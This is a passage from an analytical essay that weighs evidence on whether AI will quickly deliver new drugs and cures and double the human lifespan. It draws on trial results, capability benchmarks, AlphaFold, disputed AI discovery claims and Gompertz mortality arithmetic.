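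In April 2023, the British company BenevolentAI reported that its eczema cream was safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not reduce their itching or inflammation enough. The company then cut 180 jobs. An earlier drug from the British company Exscientia, DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that Exscientia and its partner abandoned the drug after Phase 1 despite its favourable safety record. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so this case is weaker evidence about the biology than the other failures.

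None of these failures proves much alone, because most drugs fail in Phase 2 and almost every drug for ALS has failed. Still, they fit the success rates well, since people could take the drugs safely but did not benefit enough.

### Who deserves credit for the melanoma vaccine?

Another candidate for AI's first big success is a vaccine for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient. After surgeons remove the tumour, technicians read its DNA and compare it with DNA from the patient's healthy cells. An algorithm then chooses up to 34 mutations that the immune system is most likely to recognise, and Moderna makes mRNA that prompts the immune system to attack cells carrying them. Patients take the vaccine with Keytruda, a Merck drug that makes immune cells more aggressive.

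In a 2024 paper in *The Lancet*, Jeffrey Weber and colleagues reported on 157 patients at high risk of relapse. During the study, 22% of those given the vaccine and Keytruda relapsed or died, compared with 40% of those given Keytruda alone. The vaccine group's risk was 44% lower, but with so few patients the true reduction could have been anywhere from nothing to about 69%. The companies went on to test the vaccine in a Phase 3 trial of about 1,100 patients.

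The vaccine could not exist without software, since no person could rank thousands of mutated fragments for each patient within a few weeks. But the trial was not designed to measure what the algorithm added, because no patients received a vaccine whose mutations were picked by a simpler rule. Such a rule might work nearly as well, because only a few of the vaccine's 34 targets need to be right. The central idea, that tumour mutations make good vaccine targets, came from immunologists, and the mRNA came from decades of laboratory work. AI deserves some of the credit for making a personal treatment quickly enough to be useful, but much less for the discovery that such treatments might work.

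### Promises with dates

Chris Gibson, co-founder of Recursion, often predicted that the company would develop 100 drugs in ten years, a promise that is unusually easy to check. When Levine interviewed him for a podcast on rare diseases, the plan was to find new uses for compounds that other drug makers had abandoned, which should have been quicker than inventing new ones. Recursion was founded in 2013 and was still working on its first drug in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It lost $464 million in 2024.

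By then its robots were running up to 2.2 million experiments a week on 50 types of human cell. If the number of experiments were the main constraint, Recursion would have been among the most productive drug companies in history. Its record is what we would expect from Scannell and Bosley's calculation if pictures of cells in a dish poorly predict what happens in patients. Gibson stepped down as chief executive in November 2025. His successor, Najat Khan, talks about moving "from promise to proof to product", according to Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*.

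Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, has made smaller promises and is late in meeting them. It planned to design molecules with successors to AlphaFold.

| Date | What the company said about its first human trial |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Hassabis expected AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of the year |
| July 2025 | Its president, Colin Murdoch, said it was getting ready to test drugs in people |
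| January 2026 | Hassabis expected the first trials by the end of 2026 |
| 17 November 2026 | The company announced $5 billion in new funding, with programmes moving "towards clinical trials" and no date |

CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported the first postponement of Isomorphic's clinical trials. The November announcement did not withdraw the second target, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out that it did not name a first candidate. BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* noted that Isomorphic had by then raised at least $7.7 billion without disclosing a drug in trials.

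A one-year delay is ordinary in this industry, and Isomorphic, which began in 2021, has not yet taken as long as the median AI company in the cancer conference's count. Its software also seems to be improving. In its own tests, the company reports, its new system correctly predicts where a small molecule sits on a protein about half the time in the hardest cases, twice as often as AlphaFold 3. The delay is still informative because it came entirely before human trials, in the work that AI is supposed to speed up most, and was not caused by patients, regulators or the slow course of disease. Hassabis's hope of cutting drug development to months or weeks needs a large discount for delay if his own company, with Alphabet's backing, has spent five years on the first part.

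### No approvals yet

The FDA has not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on 18 November 2026. None of the tracked drugs that are undisputedly AI-discovered or AI-designed has finished Phase 3.

AI has already helped patients by finding a new use for a drug already on sale. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help people with Covid-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In large trials, it later reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in May 2022. Baricitinib does not count as AI-designed because Eli Lilly already sold it, and doctors could test it quickly because they already knew a safe dose. The pandemic also supplied patients and money for trials on a scale that other diseases lack.

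After the decision on zasocitinib in March 2027, the next main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029, from two trials of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that the American company Generate Biomedicines refined with AI. An approved asthma drug already blocks the same target, so these trials, like zasocitinib's, mainly test the molecule rather than the target. Rentosertib's results, from the first Phase 3 test of a target that AI chose, are due at least seven months after the end of that period.

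## Whether today's AI is different enough to expect a different result

The drugs in those trials came from AI tools of around 2020 that each did one job, such as ranking molecules or reading pictures of cells. Earlier medical systems were just as narrow. MYCIN covered only severe infections, and doctors had to train Watson for each kind of cancer. A current model such as Anthropic's Claude is one program that writes software, proves theorems, searches DNA databases and designs proteins. Its predecessors of three years ago could do little of this. Researchers can give it a task and come back the next day for the result, which nobody could do with the systems behind the earlier promises.

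This is a good reason to expect more from AI in general, but the medical promise depends both on powerful AI arriving by about 2031 and on cures following within about five years. A result can be strong evidence about the arrival and almost no evidence about the cures, so it needs a separate likelihood ratio for each. The ratio for the cures is conditional on powerful AI arriving. Nobody can measure these ratios, so any figure is a rough judgement, precise enough to tell 1 from 3 but not 1.1 from 1.2.

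### What the capability tests measure

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time skilled people take to do them. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

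Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over a year. This trend is moving towards Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes doing tasks that take days or weeks. But an AI that fails at half of month-long tasks would not meet that definition, and METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most research because someone has decided in advance what counts as success.

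If powerful AI is going to arrive by 2031, a rise like this in test results was almost certain to appear first. The rise could also have happened if powerful AI is not going to arrive by then, since trends often run for years before they flatten. Assuming a one-in-three chance of a rise in that case, the rise is about three times as likely with an arrival by 2031 as without one, which is substantial evidence for the arrival. It is almost no evidence for the cures, because the tests involve no cells, patients or regulators.

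Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the hardest group. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. Models are also solving previously unsolved problems. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that models are solving several a month from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

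These results largely answer the objection that AI can only repeat its training data. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a mathematician can check a proof at a desk, and sometimes a computer can do it, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would both profit from a more sweeping claim, yet Anthropic acknowledges that most AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly quick, and Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect fields where computers can check results to advance faster than the rest.

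Larger computers and better training produced the gains in both task length and mathematics. Someone who has already applied a ratio of 3 for one should therefore add little for the other, rather than multiply by another 3.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Powerful AI would come sooner if AI sped up research on AI itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude had led. The rise is steep enough to matter even if the ratings overstate Claude's role.

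Anthropic also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Both findings can be true because, under Amdahl's law, a large contribution can produce a modest speed-up. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would run only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require eliminating half of the work. This calculation is crude, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time.

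Other reports also describe slower gains on real research than on tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had written the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had been flat.

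These reports count only slightly against an early arrival, with a ratio of perhaps 0.8, because a laboratory could be five years from powerful AI without having doubled its pace. They matter more as a warning about medicine. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, with no cells to grow or volunteers to recruit, and Anthropic's staff can use the best models before anyone else. If even they have not doubled their pace, there is little reason to expect today's models to have transformed biology. Amodei did not claim that they had when he spoke to STAT in July.

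### What AlphaFold solved

AlphaFold is the best example of AI solving a hard problem in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape often meant growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, which could take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from the chain alone with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with laboratory results.

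Predicting protein structures suited machine learning very well. Most of the proteins had one correct structure, and a computer could score a guess by measuring how far each part was from its true position. Biologists had been depositing structures in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Related proteins in other species gave further clues, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. The contest organisers used unpublished structures, so no team could do well by memorising answers.

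Most medical questions have none of these advantages. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who helps lead Anthropic's life sciences work, says in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* that biology often offers "no single unambiguous source of truth" for training a model. Experts may agree on an answer without anyone knowing whether it is correct. An archive showing which of 170,000 compounds cure Alzheimer's would be ideal, but each entry would require a clinical trial.

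AlphaFold's measured effect on drug discovery has been useful but limited. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, reported that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 increased their output of new experimental structures by more than 40%. These early users may have been more productive anyway, and determining a structure is only an early step in developing a drug.

Laboratory tests are more direct evidence. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched huge libraries of virtual molecules for ones that would bind to two human receptors, using AlphaFold's predicted shapes in one search and shapes from experiments in the other. They then made and tested the best candidates, and about the same share from each search bound to the receptors. So AlphaFold's predictions can replace experimental structures in at least some projects, which helps most where no experimental structure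 exists. Feng Ren and colleagues (2023) used a predicted structure for CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. They made only seven compounds and found one that bound to it, all within 30 days of choosing the target.

Problems at other steps of drug development can cancel the benefit of AlphaFold's protein structures. Felix Wong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used AlphaFold's structures for 296 bacterial proteins to predict which ones known antibacterial compounds would bind to. When they checked 12 of the proteins in the laboratory, the predictions were no better than chance. Predictions based on experimentally determined structures were about as bad, so the weak point was the software that predicts binding, which has improved since that 2022 study. Derek Lowe, a drug chemist who writes for *Science*, argued the same year that a lack of protein structures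 rarely limits the speed of drug development, since most failures come from bad targets or unforeseen side effects.

We can conclude almost nothing yet from the lack of an approved drug based on AlphaFold. DeepMind opened its database of predicted protein shapes in July 2021. A company that chose a new target that month and worked at the pace Narasimhan describes would not have given the drug to its first volunteer until mid-2025.

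AlphaFold is modest evidence that AI will deliver the promised cures, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5. An AI that has solved one major biological problem is more likely to solve others than one that has solved none. The ratio is no higher than that because predicting protein structures was easier for AI than most biological problems, and people cite AlphaFold as an example because it worked.

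### From designs to laboratory results

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Anthropic's scientists picked 15 targets and wrote a long set of instructions, then gave no further scientific guidance. Claude chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran publicly available design programs and discarded the weaker candidates. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of its designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

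Between 23% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. Anthropic took the typical rate from a database of other people's designs, often for different targets, so the comparison is loose. The fairest comparison is for a protein called RBX1, for which a company had already run a public contest. Claude's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the contestants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner's. On another target, a smooth bacterial protein with little for a binder to attach to, all 90 designs failed.

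These results are impressive and come with data that others can check. They show a general model directing specialist programs on its own for a day or two, which is part of what Amodei means by powerful AI. They are weaker evidence about cures. Anthropic itself points out that binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug and that tight binding is only the first step towards one. The arthritis drug Humira already blocks TNFα, one of the hardest targets. As with zasocitinib, AI helped with the molecule after other people had found the target.

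Anthropic also had Claude analyse a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a compound. Claude processed the two sets in 23 and 19 minutes and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's staff had spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum, but their finished report came four days after the first measurement, so nearly all the time AI could save was time the sample spent waiting in a queue.

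Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a similar gap in protein engineering. One project that used AI took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to 12 months. The scientists who ran it thought better planning could have cut it to two months, and that a laboratory running without a break might need only one or two weeks. These larger savings depend more on couriers, machines and schedules than on better designs.

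Other groups have used AI to create things that work in a dish. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, led a team that designed a new enzyme that binds and cuts DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. Scientists at the Arc Institute used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses killed *E. coli* effectively, as the institute's co-founder Patrick Collison reports in *Arc Discoveries*. Tests on bacteria in a dish take only hours, which is why results like these come first.

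### A trial with 153 beginners

AI models can also advise people who do the laboratory work by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such advice helps. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to AI models or to only the internet. The participants then spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. The researchers wanted to know whether AI would help amateurs do dangerous biology, but their result also bears on how much AI speeds up ordinary laboratory work.

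Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). Such small numbers could hide a large effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, so that about ten people finished instead of five, chance alone could easily have produced that gap. Results on the individual tasks were more encouraging. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

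The trial is weak evidence against quick medical progress, with a ratio only slightly below 1. It tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Medical research also relies on experts, who already know how to keep cells alive and can tell when a result looks wrong. The trial does suggest that written advice is a poor substitute for hands-on practice, at least for beginners. Robots might eventually remove that limit, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, doubts this will happen soon because a good student does fiddly one-off tasks almost by instinct. He says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that today's machines are not close to matching this.

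### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Amodei told the United Nations that AI could bring "profound progress in the near future" on diseases that have plagued people for millennia. The same day his company, Anthropic, published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which credited Claude with the discovery after "only high-level direction from our scientists".

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five known examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to look for interesting new ones. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

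One copy of the AI agent, reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a repeating pattern, similar to the repeats in CRISPR, beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that the virus makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats while infecting a cell. They named the system ART. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the repeats and a partner gene beside them. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

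Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He had also used Claude heavily and shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper on the system. The New York Times looked at messages and figures that seemed to confirm his account of his own work (its report appears in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems.

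Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre does not claim to have proof that his work reached the model. He told CNN he thought it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, wrote on his laboratory's website that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and he told CNN that AI agents are very good at tedious searching when experts direct them, according to Scripps News.

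A similar question arose in 2025 over Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. In two days it suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, an answer that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years establishing but had not published. It later emerged that the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer.

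Mestre's group almost certainly found the system first. Whether Claude found it independently is unsettled, and the answer affects how much the case counts as evidence about the arrival of powerful AI. An independent discovery would show that a model can notice something nobody told it to look for, in a field with few experts, and would justify a ratio of perhaps 1.5. If the information leaked or the search was heavily guided, the ratio falls to about 1.

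Who is right hardly matters for the cures. CRISPR took 36 years to go from the first sighting of the repeats to an approved treatment. The new repeats are near the start of that path, though better tools should shorten it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted by Scripps News, thinks most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and having useful knowledge. We would expect AI to find such patterns quickly whether or not it goes on to cure most diseases.

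### Treatments that AI has proposed

Researchers have also used a few AI systems to find possible treatments. In 2020 scientists at MIT trained a model on compounds that do and do not kill bacteria, then used it to search a library of drugs and former drug candidates. The model identified halicin, an abandoned diabetes compound, which killed resistant bacteria in mice. Five years later nobody had begun testing halicin in people. New antibiotics earn little money because doctors use them sparingly, which a better model cannot change.

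Two more recent proposals have got as far as tests in cells. FutureHouse, the research organisation that Sam Rodriques runs, announced in 2025 that its AI system had suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for a common form of blindness in old age. People did the laboratory work, and the drug made retinal cells better at clearing debris. Other scientists had already linked that class of drug to the disease, so the idea was not entirely new. Later that year, researchers at Google and Yale used a model trained on gene activity to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumours easier for the immune system to detect, but only alongside a weak immune signal. In human cells, the combination raised the relevant markers by about half.

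Most promising laboratory findings go no further, as Ioannidis and his colleagues found when they followed up 101 promising papers. To get a different result, AI would have to propose much better ideas than the ones in those papers, and experiments on cells in a dish cannot show whether it has.

One AI proposal has already helped a patient. David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has Castleman disease, a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. He and his colleagues used AI to rank about 4,000 existing drugs as possible treatments for its most severe form. The top-ranked drug was adalimumab, sold as Humira. They gave it to a man who had run out of other options and was about to enter hospice care, and he was still in remission almost two years later, when they published the case in 2025. One remission without a comparison group is weak evidence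 that the drug works in general.

Finding new uses for existing drugs suits Amodei's deadline better than inventing new drugs, because researchers can skip the years of work before human trials and sometimes the first trial. AI may well find useful matches for many rare diseases that no company has studied. The Castleman case therefore has a ratio of perhaps 2 for a modest promise, such as new treatments for dozens of neglected conditions by 2036. For the promise to cure most diseases, the ratio stays close to 1, because existing drugs cannot cure a disease that none of them affects, and researchers have already tried a great many of them against Alzheimer's disease and most advanced cancers.

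Having AI forecast trial results before the trials finish could provide better evidence about cures. Insilico, the company behind rentosertib, has tried this with software that predicts whether drugs will pass Phase 2. Its scientists published their forecasts in advance, and in 2023 they reported that 79% of those they could check had been correct. But about 71% of drugs fail in Phase 2, so predicting failure every time would have scored nearly as well. A model that clearly beat that simple rule on several hundred trials would be picking up something about human disease that today's animal tests miss. Enough Phase 2 trials finish each year to run this test within a year or two, without extra patients.

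## Whether the human lifespan could double

Most of Amodei's predictions concern diseases, and a trial can usually show within a few years whether a treatment works. His prediction that the human lifespan will double to about 150 is harder to fulfil, because curing every major disease would raise lifespan only part of the way to 150. It is also harder to check, because nobody has lived to 123.

"Lifespan" can mean life expectancy or maximum lifespan. Life expectancy is the average age at which people would die if today's death rates at every age stayed the same, and it is about 84 in the longest-lived countries. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached, which is 122, by Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky notes in *From Life Span to Health Span* that people often treat the two as interchangeable. A maximum lifespan of 150 would exceed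 Calment's record by 23%, while a life expectancy of 150 would be nearly 80% higher than today's in the richest countries. Amodei mixes the two measures, using averages for humans and maximums for animals.

### Is 150 "on trend"?

Amodei's main argument is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another century of progress, compressed by AI, would double it again. He concedes in a footnote that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease. He still relies on the trend because a smooth trend in anything complex combines many different parts, and he thinks human science would probably find a way to continue it. He repeated the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that if doubling the lifespan would take people 100 years, AI might do it in 5 to 10, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human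 Lifespans*.

The trend does not point to 150, even if it continues. Amodei's starting point of 40 is low for rich countries. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts life expectancy in the most advantaged ones at around 50 by 1900, so it rose by about 60% there over the century. Amodei also extrapolates by multiplying, whereas adding another 35 years to 75 gives 110. The demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel, among the best-known optimists about longevity, reported in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years a decade since 1840. Another century at that pace would raise today's 84 to about 109.

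Much of the first doubling came from saving children. *The Complexity of Biological Ageing* gives a simple example. If half of all babies die in their first year and the rest live to 80, life expectancy is 40. If the other half also lived to 80, life expectancy would double, although no adult would live longer. American life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the 20th century, but a 65-year-old in 2000 could expect to live only about six years longer than a 65-year-old in 1900. In most rich countries today, fewer than one child in 100 dies before age 20. If those children all lived to 80 instead, life expectancy would rise by less than a year.

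Optimists can reply that life expectancy kept rising after falling child deaths, once the main source of gains, had little more to add. When child deaths became rare, death rates among older people began to fall. They have fallen markedly since 1950, as *The Remarkable Improvements in Survival at Older Ages* argues against the view that medicine could not reduce deaths in old age. Whether a new source of gains can take over again depends on how death rates rise with age.

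### How the risk of death grows

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise by a constant percentage with each year of age. His law is usually written

hazard at age *x* = *α* × e^(*βx*),

where the hazard is the probability of dying within a year at a given age. The number *α* sets the overall level of risk, and *β* sets how fast it climbs. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, describes comparisons of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at several dates. The level of risk differed greatly between them, but after about 40 the hazard doubled roughly every eight years in all of them. It did so even among Australian prisoners of war in Japanese camps in 1945, who died at far higher rates than civilians at home. The law fits less well at extreme ages, where the rise may flatten.

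One way to lengthen life is to lower the risk of death at every adult age without changing how fast that risk rises with age. Halving the risk gives a person the risk of someone eight years younger, so it adds about eight years of life. Adding 70 years takes 70 ÷ 8 = 8.75 halvings, or dividing the risk by 2^8.75, which is about 430. An 80-year-old who now has a 5% chance of dying within the year would have a chance of about one in 9,000, roughly that of a schoolchild.

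The other way is to slow the climb. Take an illustrative rich country where the hazard is 0.05% at age 30 and doubles every eight years, which gives an average age at death of 83. If ageing ran at half speed, the hazard would double every 16 years. The result depends heavily on when the slowing starts:

| Ageing slows to half speed | Average age at death now | Average age at death with the change |
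|---|---|---|
| From birth | 83 | 150 |
| From age 30 | 83 | 121 |
| From age 60 | 86, for those who reach 60 | 99 |

These figures leave out accidents, which would lower the larger ones by a few years. Halving the speed of ageing would raise the average lifespan to Amodei's 150 years only for people treated from birth. Someone who started treatment at 60 would gain 13 years. For people who start treatment at 30 to average 150, ageing would have to slow to about a third of its present speed.

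Slowing the rise in death risk with age would also make lifespans more unequal. *Drewnowski's index to measure lifespan variation* (2021) simulates the two ways of lengthening life under Gompertz's law and finds that a slower rise spreads deaths over a wider range of ages.

No human population has yet slowed the rise in the risk of death with age. Kirkwood cites evidence from Vaupel that *β* has been the same in all populations, past and present, while only *α* has changed. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *Compensation Effect of Mortality*, disagree that *β* is constant, but their result is more discouraging. Using United Nations data for 241 countries and regions, they found that where young adults are safer, the risk of death later rises faster, so death rates converge at about age 95. They found almost the same age of convergence in data from before the 1960s. If they are right, half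 a century of medical progress made people safer at 50 and 70 without slowing the rise in risk that leads to death in their nineties.

### Why curing cancer adds about three years

By the same arithmetic, eliminating cancer would add a little under three years of life. Cancer causes about 22% of American deaths. If that share were the same at every adult age, eliminating cancer would lower the hazard to 78% of its present level. That is about a third of a halving, and a full halving adds eight years. Eliminating heart disease, which causes 31% of deaths, would add a little over four years.

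Estimates from full tables of death rates agree closely. The American figures below come from Olshansky's *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* and the government's *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*. The Chinese figures come from *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019*.

| Cause of death removed | Population | Gain in life expectancy |
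|---|---|---|
| Cancer | United States | About 3 years |
| Heart disease | United States | Almost 4 to 4.5 years |
| Cancer | China | 2.7 years |
| Heart disease, strokes and other cardiovascular disease | China | 8.1 years |
| Respiratory disease | China | 0.9 years |
| Diabetes | China | 0.2 years |

China's cardiovascular figure is so much larger because these diseases, strokes included, cause more than 40% of deaths there.

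Each gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old and also at high risk from other diseases, which demographers call competing risks. A woman cured of cancer at 75 still has a 75-year-old's heart, arteries and brain, and by 83 her risk of dying of something else will have doubled. According to *Hacking Aging*, which treats ageing as the common cause of the major diseases, the risk of each one rises with age at about the same pace as the risk of death.

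Olshansky also calculated that life expectancy would be about 90 if cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes were all eliminated. Amodei's promises about disease therefore give little support to his promise about lifespan. If medicine prevented 90% of adult deaths at every age, people would live about 27 years longer, to around 110 on average. Reaching 150 through cures alone would require preventing more than 99.7% of those deaths.

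### Olshansky's two forecasts

Amodei trusts a trend that Olshansky has spent more than three decades arguing against. Most forecasters in 1990 extended past improvements into the future, but in *In search of Methuselah*, Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990) calculated how far death rates would have to fall to produce a given life expectancy. They found that a life expectancy of 100 would require larger cuts than curing the main diseases of old age would bring. They predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85, with women at 88 and men at 82, unless someone found a way to slow ageing.

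In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, Olshansky and three new colleagues checked the prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest, including Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. Life expectancy rose by an average of six and a half years over that period, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, an account from Olshansky's university, UIC. That is about 0.22 years per calendar year, below the 0.3 that the researchers had set as the threshold for "radical life extension". The improvement had slowed in most of these places, and in the United States it had nearly stopped even before Covid-19.

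They also estimated that, at recent death rates, an average of 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that the figures were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%. To raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, death rates would have to fall by 9.5% at all ages, close to the 8% that Gompertz's law implies. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% fall, more than twice what the law implies, which may be partly due to the researchers' method. Their other main result, that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death, fits the law well.

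This is strong evidence about what ordinary medicine can do, because the ten places are rich, well documented and had good reason to keep improving. The ceiling is not exact, since CDC (2026) puts life expectancy for Asian Americans at 85.8, and the richest 1% of Americans had already reached 87 for men and 89 for women by 2014. But even people with the best care and healthiest habits seem to live only a few years longer than everyone else, and 150 is more than 60 years beyond their life expectancy.

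### The case for slowing ageing

Olshansky's critics mostly accept his numbers but dispute his title, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. Aubrey de Grey, who leads a foundation that seeks treatments for ageing, complained that the paper proves only that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, and gives no reason to call that breakthrough implausible. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, a Harvard researcher on ageing argued more mildly that we can't tell from past records whether a new kind of treatment will work. The critics' logic is right, and Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more money spent on slowing ageing.

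Biology gives some reason for hope. Kirkwood reports that the risk of death doubles every 220 days in house mice, against about eight and a half years in people, so evolution can change the pace of ageing greatly, even among mammals. Amodei's example of turtles that live 200 years supports the same point. Neither example shows that a drug can change the pace in an adult whose body has already formed. In worms, silencing one gene can nearly double lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of life extension. Such effects tend to be smaller in longer-lived animals. Two long American studies restricted monkeys' diets, and the monkeys lived longer in only one of them.

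Amodei writes that existing drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but he does not name the drugs. The best-known results are in mice. In 2025, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Germany lengthened mice's lives by about 30% by combining rapamycin, a transplant drug, with trametinib, a cancer drug. But most laboratory mice die of cancer, and both drugs slow tumours, so part of the gain may come from treating cancer, which in people adds about three years. If a 25% to 50% gain did carry over in full, the human record would rise from 122 to between 152 and 183, and life expectancy would rise to between 105 and 126. The rat results are therefore much better evidence for a maximum human lifespan of 150 than for an average of 150.

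Human trials have produced far less. In 2019 resTORbio gave about 1,000 older people a drug related to rapamycin to strengthen their ageing immune systems, but it failed to prevent respiratory illness. In 2020 an injection meant to clear worn-out "senescent" cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo. A year-long trial of weekly rapamycin in a little over 100 healthy adults, published in 2025, missed its main goal of reducing abdominal fat, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. According to Scientific American, in 2015 the FDA cleared a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, as a treatment for ageing, but ten years later its organisers had still not raised enough money to begin. Greater scientific ability would not change the fact that no company can expect to profit much from a drug whose patent has expired.

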